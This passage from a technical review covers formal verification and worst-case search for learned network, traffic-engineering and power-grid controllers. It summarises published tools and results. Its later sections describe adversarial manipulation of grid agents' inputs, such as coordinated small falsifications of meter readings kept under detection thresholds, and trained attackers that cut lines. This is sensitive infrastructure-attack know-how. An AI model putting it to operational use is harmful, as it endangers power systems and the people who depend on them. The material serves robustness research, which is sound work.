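whiRL, an early tool for verifying network controllers, used a verifier called Marabou. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) applied whiRL to Pensieve, the video bitrate policy, to Aurora, which sets the rate at which a computer sends packets, and to DeepRM, which schedules jobs in a computing cluster. They chose situations in which the right behaviour is obvious. Aurora, for example, should eventually raise its sending rate when conditions are excellent, which they defined as ten measurements in a row with latency within 1% of the lowest seen so far, almost no change in latency and no packet loss.

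whiRL found a case in which Aurora keeps cutting its rate until it reaches the minimum and stays there. Under heavy packet loss, Aurora may also hold its rate steady when it should slow down. Pensieve can play all but the first few seconds of a 36-second video at the lowest quality, even though every piece downloads quickly. DeepRM may try to start a job when the cluster has no free processor or memory. whiRL also proved that Pensieve does not keep choosing higher quality on a very poor connection, at least for runs of up to eight steps.

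A "sooner or later" property involves more than one decision. To cover k decisions, whiRL places k copies of the network side by side and requires each copy's input to be the previous copy's history, shifted by one measurement. The new measurement can be almost anything, because the tool has no exact description of how the internet responds. A proof remains valid under this broad assumption, but a counterexample may contain a sequence of events that could never happen. Verification time also rises steeply with the number of steps. Checking one property of Aurora took seconds for up to three steps and hours for seven or eight, and at nine steps the verifier had no answer after a day.

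Eliyahu and colleagues advise taking their negative results "with a grain of salt", partly because some of the systems have extra rules that override the neural network. They also had to replace Aurora's original activation function with ReLUs and retrain the network, because Marabou could not handle the original function. Strictly speaking, the Aurora results apply only to the retrained network.

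A more basic limitation is that the excellent conditions restrict Aurora's 30 inputs to nearly a single point. Zangooei and colleagues call such checks "point properties" and object that they cover little of what a policy may encounter and that an expert must think of each point beforehand.

### diffRL: two runs of the same policy

Their own tool, diffRL, does not need to know the right action for any input. It compares what a policy does for an observation x with what it does for a slightly different observation x + s:

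f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ t for every x in X and every s with lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ

Here π is the policy, and s is the perturbation, which changes the observation but not the real network. The bounds lᵢ and uᵢ limit the change to each input, f measures how the action changes, and t is the tolerance. Different choices of f and the bounds define different properties.

For robustness, every input may move by up to ε in either direction, and f is the size of the resulting change in the action, |π(x) − π(x + s)|. A small measurement error should never change the action much. For monotonicity, usually only one input moves, in one direction, and f measures how far the action moves in the wrong direction. For example, Pensieve should not pick a much lower bitrate when the measured throughput rises.

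diffRL writes both runs into one set of equations. The rule "take the action with the highest score" is hard for verifiers to handle, so diffRL lists every pair of actions that would break the property and checks each pair separately. Pensieve, for example, has six bitrates. If a drop of three or more levels counts as a violation, there are six such pairs, and the property holds only if the verifier rules out all of them. Splitting the check this way adds no approximation.

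Zangooei and colleagues tested Pensieve, which handles video streaming, Aurora, which handles congestion control, and CMARS, which assigns radio capacity to groups of mobile users. None of them does routing, but they share the basic design of a small neural network that turns measurements into decisions. The researchers used three verifiers, Marabou, Alpha-Beta-CROWN and the commercial optimiser Gurobi, and gave each query up to ten minutes on every verifier that could process it.

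For Pensieve, most queries reached an answer when each input could vary over the middle 60% to 80% of its range, but many more timed out at the full range. A version with 27,142 parameters earned nearly the same reward as one with 103,174 and produced about 45% fewer unknowns. In about 60% of the resolved queries for the larger version, only one of the two usable verifiers reached an answer while the other timed out, so an operator who relied on a single verifier would have lost many of the answers.

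The worst counterexample for CMARS came from a lightly loaded network. Changing the inputs by no more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the allocation from 3 to 29 of the 30 units of capacity. This was in one of the two models that complied best overall, so a model with few violations can still have a severe one. Gurobi was the only verifier to settle every query for the two-layer models. It timed out on some queries for the three-layer models, and in one of those models Marabou found up to 30% more violations.

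For Aurora, all three verifiers proved all three properties over the middle 70% of each input's range. Over the full range, Gurobi found violations of all three properties, and the other two verifiers returned no answer.

The 70% figure applies to each input separately. This version of Aurora has nine inputs, so the middle 70% of each makes up only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the volume of possible inputs. The remaining 96% includes every case where at least one measurement is near its limit, which is when an operator would expect trouble.

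Applying the same method to a grid agent would be much harder. The 178 single topology actions on the 14-substation grid have no natural order, so "a much lower action" has no meaning. An engineer could still require that a small perturbation leave the chosen action unchanged, but this would mean ruling out 178 × 177 = 31,506 pairs of actions. At ten minutes per pair, run sequentially, the queries could take up to 219 days.

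### Neural networks for power flow

In power systems, verification has been applied to larger infrastructure, mostly to neural networks that control generators rather than switches. These networks imitate optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest generation while keeping voltages and line flows within their limits. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) used mixed-integer programming to find the exact worst violations a network could cause, which were substantial. Alternating current makes this harder because its equations multiply voltages together. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) cites earlier work that could not determine the worst line overload on a grid of 39 buses (nodes) within five hours.

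Giraud and colleagues scaled to 793 buses by proving an upper bound on the worst violation instead of computing it exactly. They pick a size of violation and use αβ-CROWN to try to prove that the network never exceeds it. If the proof succeeds, they try a smaller value. If αβ-CROWN finds a counterexample or times out, they try a larger one. They also add a fast version of the bounds to the training loss, so that training lowers the upper bound as well as the average error. The table gives voltage violations as a fraction of the nominal voltage, for neural networks that predict every voltage in the grid.

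| Grid | Worst in 5,000 tests | Proved ceiling | Proved ceiling without the added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 0.13 | 3.44 |
| 118 buses | 0.02 | 0.38 | 1.32 |
| 300 buses | 0.08 | 0.37 | 2.73 |
| 793 buses | 0.05 | 0.35 | 53.0 |

For the networks with the added loss, the true worst case lies between the first two columns. The 53.0 in the last column reflects loose bounds more than voltages. The new training method clearly helps, but a possible violation of 35% of the nominal voltage is still large, and Giraud and colleagues accept that it may have to come down before widespread use. When they report verifying all operational constraints, they mean that they proved an upper bound on the violation of each type of limit. The bound for line overloads was zero only on the 57-bus grid. Excess generator settings worry them less, because a simple rule can cut those back to their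 limits, whereas nobody sets the voltages and line flows across a grid directly.

The choice of output made much of this possible. A second design predicts only generator settings and leaves the rest to a conventional power-flow solver. This design satisfies the power balance exactly, but the verifier cannot derive bounds from the solver's repeated approximations, so the proof did not cover line flows or most voltages.

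In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) study the case closest to a topology action. Their neural network chooses which power lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk, a problem that takes more than 15 hours to solve exactly on a 118-bus grid. They varied the loads by up to 25% in either direction, along with the fire risks, and searched for the conditions under which the neural network's switching leaves the most demand unserved, even after a simulated control room adjusts generation to limit the damage. On a 24-bus grid, the search found between 2.6 and 3.6 times as much unserved demand as the worst of 100 random samples. This proves that the damage can be at least this bad, but a search of this kind cannot rule out something worse.

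Size remains the main obstacle. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) proves its neural networks valid for small power systems but only samples inputs for medium-sized ones, where it describes a rigorous guarantee as "almost assured". This extrapolation may well be right, but it has not been proved.

### Checking a policy together with a model of its surroundings

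The methods so far mostly concern a single decision. Model checking adds a description of what happens afterwards, with a probability for each possible next state. Since a fixed policy always takes the same action in the same state, policy and surroundings together form a Markov chain, a set of states with known probabilities of moving from one to another. The probability p(s) of ever reaching a failure from state s then follows from

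p(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · p(s′)

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states. A failed state has p = 1, and a state at the end of the planning period without a failure has p = 0. If an action leads straight to failure with a probability of 1%, and otherwise to a state whose own failure probability is 2%, the total is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02, or just under 3%.

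*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied this method to a policy for maintaining three bridges, a problem with infrastructure, a budget and long-delayed consequences, though no routing. Each bridge has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). Every year for 20 years, the policy chooses no work, minor work, major work or replacement for each bridge, within a budget that renews every four years. The tool starts from the initial state, obtains the policy's action, adds every state that could follow and repeats the process for each new state. The resulting model has 27,856 states and about 227,000 transitions. A model of every affordable action, including those the policy never takes, has 156,579 states and almost 51 million transitions.

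Under the trained policy, the probability that a bridge fails within the 20 years was 3.55%. Analysis of the full model showed that the best possible policy would reduce it to 0. Gross describes the trained policy as slightly above the minimum, which seems to understate the difference.

The same method revealed a flaw in the policy. When Gross altered the input for the current year so that the policy always acted as if it were in the last four years of the plan, the failure probability rose to 7.5%. The policy had learned to save on maintenance towards the end because the simulator does not penalise bridge failures after year 20. Average reward would not have revealed this flaw, which matters because a real bridge must remain standing after the plan ends.

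All these percentages are exact for the model, but Gross made up many of the model's deterioration rates and assumed that inspectors always rate a bridge correctly. The method also needs a manageable number of states. Three bridges with ten conditions each give 1,000 combinations, before counting the budget and the year, and every further bridge multiplies that by ten. COOL-MC keeps only the states that the policy can reach, so it can handle more bridges, but the number of states still eventually becomes too large.

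### What a proof leaves open

A policy can satisfy a property and still be useless. Zangooei and colleagues note that a network which always outputs the same action passes every robustness and monotonicity check, so they treat these properties as safety checks for policies that already perform well. The constants in a property also need to be justified. Eliyahu and colleagues call theirs, such as the 1% margin on latency, fairly ad hoc. A verifier cannot determine these values, so an operator would have to decide what counts as a small measurement error or an excessive response.

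The model of the network may also be wrong or out of date. The two parallel links have capacities of 10 and 5, and the policy always sends two thirds of the traffic over the first, so a verifier can prove that neither link overloads for any demand up to 15 units. If the second link's capacity drops to 2, the proof is still correct for the original capacities but no longer applies to the network.

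An engineer can guard against this by letting the second capacity vary between 2 and 5 in the proof. The verifier can then guarantee only demands of up to 6 units, although the two links could carry 12 even in the worst case. This gap arises because the policy does not take capacity into account, which is useful to know before deployment. The power-flow proofs need similar care because they cover only loads between 60% and 100% of nominal on a grid with one fixed layout. A topology action or the loss of a line would require a new proof.

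Long runs of decisions are harder still to verify. A policy that switches back and forth between two settings every five minutes can pass every single-step check if each change is within the tolerance. Giraud and colleagues do not yet account for limits on how fast generators can change their output, so two settings may each be safe even though the generators cannot move from one to the other in time. whiRL checks sequences, but its longest proofs covered about ten steps, whereas a simulated month on the 14-substation grid has 8,064. COOL-MC can cover a whole planning period, given a small enough model with credible probabilities.

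A proof also applies only to the weights that the verifier examined. When Zangooei and colleagues checked Pensieve at several stages of training, some queries that had been safe later became unsafe. An operator that retrains its policy whenever the network changes would have to rerun the proofs each time, and use the old policy or a conventional controller until they finish.

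## Searching for the conditions in which a policy fails

An operator who cannot prove that a policy is safe can still search for the conditions in which it performs worst. The search runs the policy in a simulator for as many steps as the simulator allows, so it can handle systems too large or complicated for a verifier.

Recorded traffic is a poor place to look for conditions in which a policy fails. The GEANT record on which Perry and colleagues tested DOTE covers four months in 15-minute steps, so the quarter they kept for testing has about 2,880 intervals. Suppose a policy matches the optimum in all of them except during one bad hour, when its fullest link is six times as full as it needs to be. Its average ratio to the optimum is then (2,876 × 1 + 4 × 6) / 2,880, or about 1.007. The 99th percentile is still 1, because the four bad intervals are only 0.14% of the total. If such an hour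 comes once a year on average, the test month has about an 8% chance of containing one.

A learned routing policy can perform well on average and still fail badly on particular traffic demands. In *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control*, Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues (2026) trained two learned traffic engineering systems until each exceeded 99.5% accuracy on traffic kept out of training. They then constructed demands for which each system delivered less than half the traffic that the best routing would have delivered.

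### Low scores and avoidable failures

A search for the conditions in which a policy scores lowest can miss those in which it falls furthest below the best available method. Suppose the policy scores 20 in one scenario, where the best method scores 22, and 50 in another, where the best method scores 95. The search picks the first scenario, although a better policy would gain only 2 points there. Perhaps a link has lost most of its capacity, and most of the traffic cannot get through whatever the algorithm does. The search passes over the second scenario because 50 is higher than 20, even though the policy scores 45 points below the best method there.

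An unchecked search for low scores keeps removing capacity until every method scores 0. On a simulated power grid, it would disconnect lines until every agent ended in a blackout. Hè and colleagues object that several earlier testing tools for network controllers have this problem, since they minimise the controller's raw reward and often find outages in which no policy could succeed.

A search for regret reverses the ranking of the two scenarios, because their regrets are 2 and 45. Hè and colleagues give a measured example with Sage, a congestion-control policy like Aurora. On a fast link with occasional packet loss, Sage treated each loss as a sign of congestion and slowed down sharply. On the same link, its throughput was 94% lower than that of BBR, a conventional algorithm.

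Computing regret requires knowing the best achievable result. In traffic engineering, a linear program gives this result. It is much harder to find for a controller like Sage, whose actions change the conditions it faces moments later.

### Full models, gradients and trial and error

Conventional algorithms have hidden worst cases too, and the search methods for learned policies grew out of work on them. Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*, built a tool called MetaOpt for heuristics, the fast approximate methods that operators use when exact ones take too long. It looks for the input I that maximises

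Best(I) − Heuristic(I)

where I could be a set of traffic demands and the two terms are the amounts of traffic that the optimum and the heuristic deliver. One heuristic it can analyse is demand pinning, which sends every small demand along its shortest path and optimises only the large ones. The small demands may fill a link that a large demand needs, even though they could have taken a longer, empty path.

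MetaOpt turns both terms into a single problem for an optimisation solver. Its developers used patterns in the inputs it found to modify a heuristic, which cut the gap by a factor of 12.5. *MetaEase*, a 2026 paper on a related tool, reports that a heuristic Microsoft formerly used on its WAN falls 30% short of the optimum for certain inputs. Microsoft could respond by building 30% more capacity, dropping 30% of the demand, or detecting those inputs and switching to another algorithm.

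This approach is called white-box because the user has to describe the whole algorithm mathematically, which can be laborious even for simple steps. Selecting the largest fifth of the demands takes a few lines of code, but a solver needs extra variables and constraints to represent the sorting. According to *MetaEase*, heuristics based on machine learning are outside MetaOpt's scope.

A black-box search needs no description of the policy. It tries an input, measures the gap, changes the input a little and keeps the change if the gap grows. *MetaEase* shows that such a search can miss a large gap even on a network of four nodes with five demands. The search ran for 20 minutes from each of four random starting points and found a gap of 0 each time. It found a gap of 398 in five minutes from a hand-built starting point, with one demand of 200 and the others at 1.

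*End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems* (Namyar, Schapira and colleagues, 2024) proposed a gray-box method that doesn't require a precise model of every component. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, the method still needs some formal modelling and the system's gradients, which measure how the result changes with each input. Unlike training, the search leaves the weights fixed and adjusts the demands.

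The two parallel links with capacities of 10 and 5 can serve as an example. The best split always sends two thirds of the demand d over the first link, which loads both links to d/15. Suppose that a neural network has instead learned to send the share 0.5 + 0.02d over the first link. This is right for a demand of about 8.3, the typical value in its training data. At a demand of 12, it loads the first link to 88.8%, although the best split would load it to only 80%. One more unit of demand would raise the policy's load on the first link by about 9.8 percentage points and the optimal load by 6.7, so the gap has a gradient of about 3.1 points per unit. Because the gradient is positive, the search raises the demand and recalculates until it reaches the largest demand that the engineer allows, say 15. The policy now loads the first link to 120%, although the two links together could just carry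 everything. An engineer could have found this failure by drawing a graph, but that isn't practical with thousands of demands, whereas the gradient shows which way to change all of them at once.

Namyar and colleagues' search found that a state-of-the-art learned traffic engineering pipeline can perform six times worse than the optimum, which they describe as much worse than its designers had found. DOTE's designers, for example, reported results within 3.8% of the oracle under random changes in demand. *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* (2025) also found that DOTE's link utilisation was comparable to a conventional design's on average, but worse for the demands farthest from its training data.

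Random changes in demand mostly cancel out across a network, whereas a search can push many demands in whichever direction does the most harm. A tiny range of demands might therefore produce the factor of six, and an operator cannot tell from the factor alone how much traffic would be lost. If it refers to link utilisation, the fullest link could be at 60% instead of 10%, which would harm nobody, or at 300% instead of 50%, in which case it could carry only a third of the traffic assigned to it.

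Alizadeh and colleagues report that neither MetaOpt nor the gradient method can analyse Teal, because it combines a neural network with conventional optimisation. Their own tool, LENS, only needs to run the system and score the result. A reinforcement-learning agent edits the traffic demands and receives the gap as its reward, so it can learn which kinds of edit widen the gap. After a first round, LENS replaces each demand in turn with other permitted values. If the gap usually shrinks, that demand matters, so LENS freezes it and continues searching over the rest.

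LENS was tested on Teal and on LMTE, which feeds an encoding of the traffic and the network through a language model. On Google's B4 topology, the gap reached 64.7% of total link capacity for Teal and 57.5% for LMTE. No routing can deliver more traffic than the links' total capacity, so each system lost at least that percentage of the traffic that could have been delivered.

### ReGuard: regret over a whole run

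Traffic engineering can treat each set of demands separately. Congestion control cannot, since sending too fast now fills a queue and delays packets later. Hè and colleagues built their tool, ReGuard, for controllers of this kind. A scenario e is a sequence of conditions, such as a link's bandwidth, packet loss and delay in each interval, and the controller's regret in that scenario is

R(e) = J(π*, e) − J(π, e)

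where J is the expected total reward over the run, π is the learned controller, and π* is whichever method from a fixed set does best in that scenario.

The outer search uses a second reinforcement-learning agent to find the scenario with the largest regret. At each step, this agent observes the state of the system, chooses the next network condition and earns a reward when the controller does badly while another method does well.

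In its inner comparison, ReGuard selects the method that the learned policy is measured against. For Sage, it runs the conventional algorithms BBR, Cubic and NewReno and takes the best result. Each runs in its own copy of the emulated network with its own queues, and ReGuard changes the link in all the copies at the same moment. For the load balancer Park, it selects from three simple rules, such as choosing the server with the shortest queue. For Pensieve, it tries every possible sequence of bitrates for the next few pieces of video and keeps the best.

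The comparison for Sage is fairer than the one for Pensieve. BBR learns about the link as it runs, just as Sage does, so when BBR outperforms Sage, a real controller could have done better. The comparison for Pensieve uses the actual bandwidth for the next few pieces of video. No player can know this in advance, so part of Pensieve's regret comes from lacking that information.

ReGuard comes with a guarantee about the scenario ẽ that it returns:

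R(ẽ) ≥ max R(e) − ε − δ

The error ε is how far the outer search falls short of the best scenario it could have found. The error δ is how far the comparison method falls short of the best one in its class, measured in the true worst scenario. If the largest possible regret is 60 points, with ε at 5 and δ at 10, then ReGuard must return a scenario with a regret of at least 45 points.

Nobody knows ε or δ in practice. Hè and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is conditional and does not guarantee that any particular search algorithm achieves a small ε. The measured regret is valid without the theorem, because a controller that loses 45 points to BBR in a run could have avoided losing them. The theorem adds an upper limit on the regret still to be found, but only if both errors can be bounded. The measured regret also depends on which methods the policy is compared with. If an algorithm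 outside the set could have scored 90 in the scenario where the policy scored 20 and the best known method scored 22, ReGuard would still report a regret of 2.

### Losses in three controllers

The abstract reports losses of 43% to 64% in the three controllers, but the detailed results support these percentages only for Sage and Park. The detailed results give Pensieve's gap on a logarithmic scale, where each extra point means a gap ten times as large.

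| Controller | Gap in normal conditions | Largest gap found by another method | Gap found by ReGuard | Share of the gap removed by the first set of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage (congestion control) | 1.7% | 40.7% (random sampling) | 63.8% | 80% |
| Park (load balancing) | 0.3% | 7.1% (Gilad and colleagues' tool) | 43.5% | 79% |
| Pensieve (video), log scale | 1.09 | 4.00 (random sampling) | 4.84 | 85% |

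The paper's abstract and introduction also describe ReGuard's lead over other methods differently. In the abstract, ReGuard's gaps are 57% to 6 times larger than those of the strongest alternatives, and in the introduction they are up to 7 times larger than those of three named tools. In the detailed results, ReGuard's gap was 1.57 times the best alternative's for Sage, 6.2 times for Park and 6.95 times for Pensieve. A gap 6.95 times as large is 5.95 times larger, which may explain the 6 in the abstract. However, the 6.95 figure comes from a comparison with random sampling, not with any of the three tools named in the introduction.

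All three are research controllers. Hè and colleagues tested Sage in an emulated network with a real Linux networking stack, and the other two in simulation. None of them chooses paths, but Park comes closest to routing because it picks a destination for each job. In the scenarios that ReGuard found, Park sent 76% of all jobs to one slow server, compared with 6% in normal conditions, and at least one fast server was idle in 98% of the steps.

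Sage's main fault was slow recovery. When the bandwidth dropped from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage cut the packets in transit from 261 to 11 and took more than nine seconds to get back to half the original number. BBR also cut back, but regained half its earlier level within 50 milliseconds.

Pensieve's worst cases are less convincing as examples of avoidable failure. In one, it chose the highest bitrate, 4,300 kilobits per second, on a link that carried only 1 kilobit per second, so each second of video would have taken 72 minutes to download. The best choice, 300 kilobits per second, would still have taken five minutes per second of video, and no viewer would have waited for either. Regret filters out scenarios in which all methods do equally badly, but it can still be high in a near-outage where even the best choice is useless.

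### Repair rules and retraining

ReGuard uses the same comparisons to repair the controller. For each high-regret run, it marks the states from which the better method outperformed the controller and records whether the controller had been too aggressive or too cautious. A rule learner turns these records into conditions on the current observation, with thresholds taken from normal operation. One rule for Sage applies when packet loss is in its top 5%, delay is in its lowest quarter and the delivery rate is in its lowest tenth. In these conditions, Sage has slowed down even though the low delay suggests that no queue has built up, so the rule raises its sending rate by a small fixed step.

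For Park and Pensieve, the rules exclude some of the options, and the controller chooses the option it ranks highest among the rest. If no rule applies, the controller's decision is unchanged.

The first set of rules removed 79% to 85% of the gaps. Hè and colleagues then searched for failures of the protected controller, added them to the data and relearned the rules from scratch. After three rounds, the largest average gap ReGuard could find for Sage was 3.8%, down from 63.8%. Park's fell to 2.4%, although this series starts from 33.5% rather than the 43.5% in the main results. The rules did less well in scenarios from Indago, another search tool, where they removed 22% of Pensieve's gap and 36% of Park's.

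The usual remedy is to retrain the neural network on the failures, but this can worsen its routing at ordinary demand. In the example of the two parallel links, the neural network sends a share 0.5 + 0.02d of the traffic over the first link, which is too much at a demand of 15. Lowering the second coefficient to about 0.011 corrects this, but it also changes the share at the typical demand of 8.3. There, the neural network now sends too much traffic over the second link, and the load on the fullest link rises from 56% to 68%. A rule that sends two thirds of the traffic over the first link whenever demand exceeds 12 would have fixed the failure without changing the routing at typical demand.

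Retraining often did this much harm in the tests, although it need not, because neural networks have many more weights. In normal conditions, retraining increased the gap by up to 24% for Pensieve and 81% for Park, and about fifteenfold for Sage, which would take its gap from 1.7% to roughly 25%. The rules reduced the gap in normal conditions by 19% to 36%.

This comparison may exaggerate the advantage of rules. The fine-tuning sets that Hè and colleagues list contain difficult scenarios but no normal traffic, so fine-tuning did little to preserve the network's ordinary behaviour. An engineer would probably add normal traffic. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest retraining on varied failures and recommend tracking the worst-case gain against any loss in average performance.

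A set of rules learned from one controller's mistakes may not suit its next version, and a rule based on a faulty reading will make a correction that the network doesn't need. But the rules are short enough for an engineer to read and, if necessary, delete.

### Choosing the allowed scenarios

Without limits on the conditions it covers, a search may return unrealistic ones, such as traffic that no customers would ever generate. ReGuard lets the operator cap packet loss, for example at 0.01%, or limit how quickly a link's capacity may change. LENS moves each edited set of demands to the nearest permitted one, and can require that most pairs of sites exchange no traffic or that distant sites exchange none.

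When Alizadeh and colleagues capped individual demands and total demand at the highest levels in the training data, the gap fell from 57.5% to 15.4% for LMTE and from 64.7% to 9.4% for Teal. These smaller gaps are still serious for systems with more than 99.5% accuracy, and operators should worry about them first.

Limits taken from past data, however, exclude any conditions more extreme than those already recorded. Traffic grows, and a failed cable or a major event can produce demands that the archive does not contain. An operator could run the search twice, once within the historical limits and once with room for growth and for failures that engineers consider possible. The second run would help show how quickly performance worsens beyond the historical limits.

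A permitted scenario may also be extremely unlikely. Each demand can lie within its historical range even if the combination would never occur, and neither tool estimates how often its scenarios arise. An operator needs that estimate to decide whether a failure justifies a repair, spare capacity or no action. Past frequency does not indicate the risk from a deliberate attacker, who can aim for the rare combination.

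### When a search finds nothing

Anyone with the same simulator can easily confirm a failure by rerunning the scenario in which a search found it. A search that finds no failure does not rule one out, because a search with a different method, budget or limits might still find one. In the four-node example from *MetaEase*, four searches in a row returned a gap of 0 even though the true gap was not 0.

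Specialised tools can mislead in the same way. On Pensieve's logarithmic scale, where the normal gap is 1.09, the three earlier tools that Hè and colleagues tested found gaps of only 1.19 to 1.29. An operator who relied on any of them might have concluded that Pensieve was robust. Random sampling found a gap of 4.00. Its success may be largely because it drew from the full range of bandwidths, given how Pensieve behaves on links with almost no bandwidth.

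One way to judge a search method is to try it on an algorithm whose worst case is known. Alizadeh and colleagues did this with the demand pinning heuristic, for which MetaOpt can compute the largest gap exactly. LENS eventually found the same gap without a model of the heuristic. In the same time, the best of the standard black-box methods found a gap less than a seventh as large. A method that succeeds on demand pinning may still fail on a neural network, but if it misses most of a known gap, then a small gap that it reports for a learned policy gives little reassurance.

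## Manipulated inputs

The searches in the previous section changed the real conditions on a network and gave the policy accurate measurements of them. An attacker may instead change the measurements the policy receives without changing the network. The policy then responds to conditions that do not exist, and its decision takes effect on the real network.

Who could manipulate a policy's inputs depends on where the measurements come from. A grid policy uses readings from meters in substations, so an attacker would have to get into the equipment that collects and forwards them. Every customer who sends data contributes to the traffic demands that DOTE receives. On the roads, vehicles and phones report their own positions, and whoever holds one may be able to make its reports misleading.

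*(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach and colleagues, 2019) sorts attackers on the internet by their access. The weakest attacker controls one or more ordinary computers and the traffic they send. A stronger one has access to a network link and can drop, delay or alter other people's packets, but cannot break their encryption. The strongest has the operator's own privileges, perhaps after tricking an employee. The paper assumes that all three know how the system works, apart from secrets such as encryption keys. Studies of neural networks also distinguish a white-box attacker, who has the policy's weights, from a black-box attacker, who can only submit observations and see the resulting actions.

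### How small errors add up

Suppose a grid policy scores action A 0.2 higher than action B. The gap depends on 100 measurements, and a 5% error in any one of them changes it by 0.01. If every meter is off by 5% in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel, and B overtakes A only about 2% of the time. An attacker who knows which direction favors B at each meter can make all 100 errors favor B, shifting the gap by 1.0, five times the amount needed, with no reading off by more than 5%. Falsifying 21 of the meters this way would be enough to put B ahead.

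A neural network often behaves much like a simple sum when changes to its inputs are small. A black-box attacker can estimate the effect of each measurement from the policy's responses, so keeping the weights secret slows the attack but does not rule it out.

### False readings and cut lines on simulated grids

*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) tested such an attack on simulated grids. The attacker could see the measurements and query the policy, but had neither the policy's weights nor a model of the grid. In one task, the controller adjusted generators and batteries to keep voltages and line flows within limits. On a 39-bus grid, changing the measurements by about 5% lowered the average reward of a PPO agent from −2.91 to −15.44, and that of a second neural agent from −1.42 to −8.21. Random noise of the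 same size did much less harm. The reward of a conventional controller, which calculates its actions from a simplified model of the grid, fell only from −1.41 to −2.44.

The same researchers also attacked a neural agent that chooses topology actions, and its reward fell by 79%, from 202 to 42. They noticed that its best few actions had very similar scores, which makes its choice easy to change. However, they had trained this agent themselves, and even without an attack it kept the grid running for an average of only about 18 steps (90 minutes). The result is therefore weak evidence of how a strong agent would perform under attack.

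*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tested stronger agents, including two that had each won a 2020 round of the grid competition. The attacker is a second trained policy that disconnects power lines, and the agent receives true readings of the damage. The attacker could target only about a sixth of the lines and could strike only once every 50 steps, or roughly four hours. Pan and colleagues also excluded lines whose loss would have immediately blacked out the grid.

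On a grid with 36 substations and 59 lines, the first winner, the KAIST agent, normally survived 738 of the 864 steps that make up three days. Under attack, it survived 35. The second winner, the PARL agent, normally survived all 864 steps but only 7 under attack. When lines were disconnected at random instead, the KAIST agent lasted 55 steps and the PARL agent 104. So the KAIST agent was mainly vulnerable to line losses in general, and the attacker's skill added little. A grid that blacks out after losing a randomly chosen line does not meet the N-1 rule.

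Keeping an agent secret gave it little protection. An attacker trained against a copy of the KAIST agent cut the time another entrant, which had placed third, lasted from 451 steps to 98. The same attack cut the KAIST agent from 790 steps to 18. Competition scores from undisturbed runs would therefore have favoured the KAIST agent, although the other agent would have suited an operator worried about sabotage better.

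### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes a policy to attacks while it is still learning. Starting from a partly trained KAIST agent, Pan and colleagues trained one version against each of three opponents that cut lines, then tested every version against all three. The table gives the steps survived out of 864, based on the worst of three evaluations of each model.

| Opponent during training | No attack | Random lines | Random, favouring loaded lines | Trained attacker |
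|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random lines | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Trained attacker | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the strongest opponent helped in every test condition, including the one without attacks. Training against random line losses left the agent slightly more exposed to the trained attacker, and it survived 24 steps instead of 46. Even with the best version of the agent, the grid blacked out after about 28 hours under that attack. The attacker in the test also appears to be the one from training, so it would have had no chance to adapt to the improved agent. Pan and colleagues leave alternating between training the attacker and training the agent to future work.

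In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, competition organisers Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) describe the opponent that RTE built for one round. Once a day it disconnects one of ten lines for four hours, choosing at random but favouring heavily loaded ones. They ran four leading agents in that round and in another without an opponent. Doing nothing scores 0, and completing a scenario scores at least 80. The three agents developed for the round with the opponent scored 10, 12 and 29 points lower when it was present. The fourth, which had not been prepared for it, dropped 39 points, from 58 to 19. They caution that one unprepared agent is too few for a firm conclusion.

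They also tested how well the agents prepared for line losses. At every step, they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and counted how many losses would cause an overload. One agent clearly did best. Another, which had scored well in the competition, did hardly better than a simple rule that only reconnects lines. It presumably scored well in the competition by reacting well after each disconnection, which helps only if there is time to react.

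### Random faults, crafted changes and learned timing

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) compares accidental errors with deliberate ones and measures how well an agent recovers. The experiments used a published reinforcement-learning agent on the simulated 14-substation grid and changed only what the agent observed. Each result is an average over 35 runs of up to 28 days.

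Their random faults imitate failures in the measurement system. Each step has a set probability of a fault in one reading of generation, load or line flow. A fifth of faults set the reading to zero, and the rest multiply it by a random factor. Faults last half an hour on average.

The estimated-gradient attack deliberately shifts the readings at every step to make the agent's best action look worse, but it changes no reading by more than 10%. This cap comes from an earlier study, which stated that the software that grids use to reconcile their measurements cannot detect changes up to that size.

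In the attack with learned timing, a second reinforcement-learning agent decides when to strike. It can do nothing, steer the grid agent towards a particular action with changes of up to 10%, or replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number. The 10% cap does not apply to the replacements.

To measure robustness, Tjhay and colleagues compare the reward and the steps survived with those of an undisturbed run, and count how many actions change. They also score how similar each changed action is to the original:

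similarity = (C + V) / 2

C is the share of switching changes that the two actions have in common, and V is the share of substations they have in common. If both actions move four connections at the same substation and two of the moves are identical, C is 0.5, V is 1 and the similarity is 0.75. A low similarity means the agent chose a very different action, perhaps in a distant part of the grid.

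Recovery time is the number of steps from the lowest point after a disturbance to the highest point that follows. It is measured separately for the reward and for how closely the grid resembles the undisturbed one.

| Disturbance | Reward and survival compared with an undisturbed run | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Similarity of changed actions | Recovery time, reward | Recovery time, grid state |
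|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults, 20% chance per step | Above 90% | 6.1 | 0.005 | 527 | 331 |
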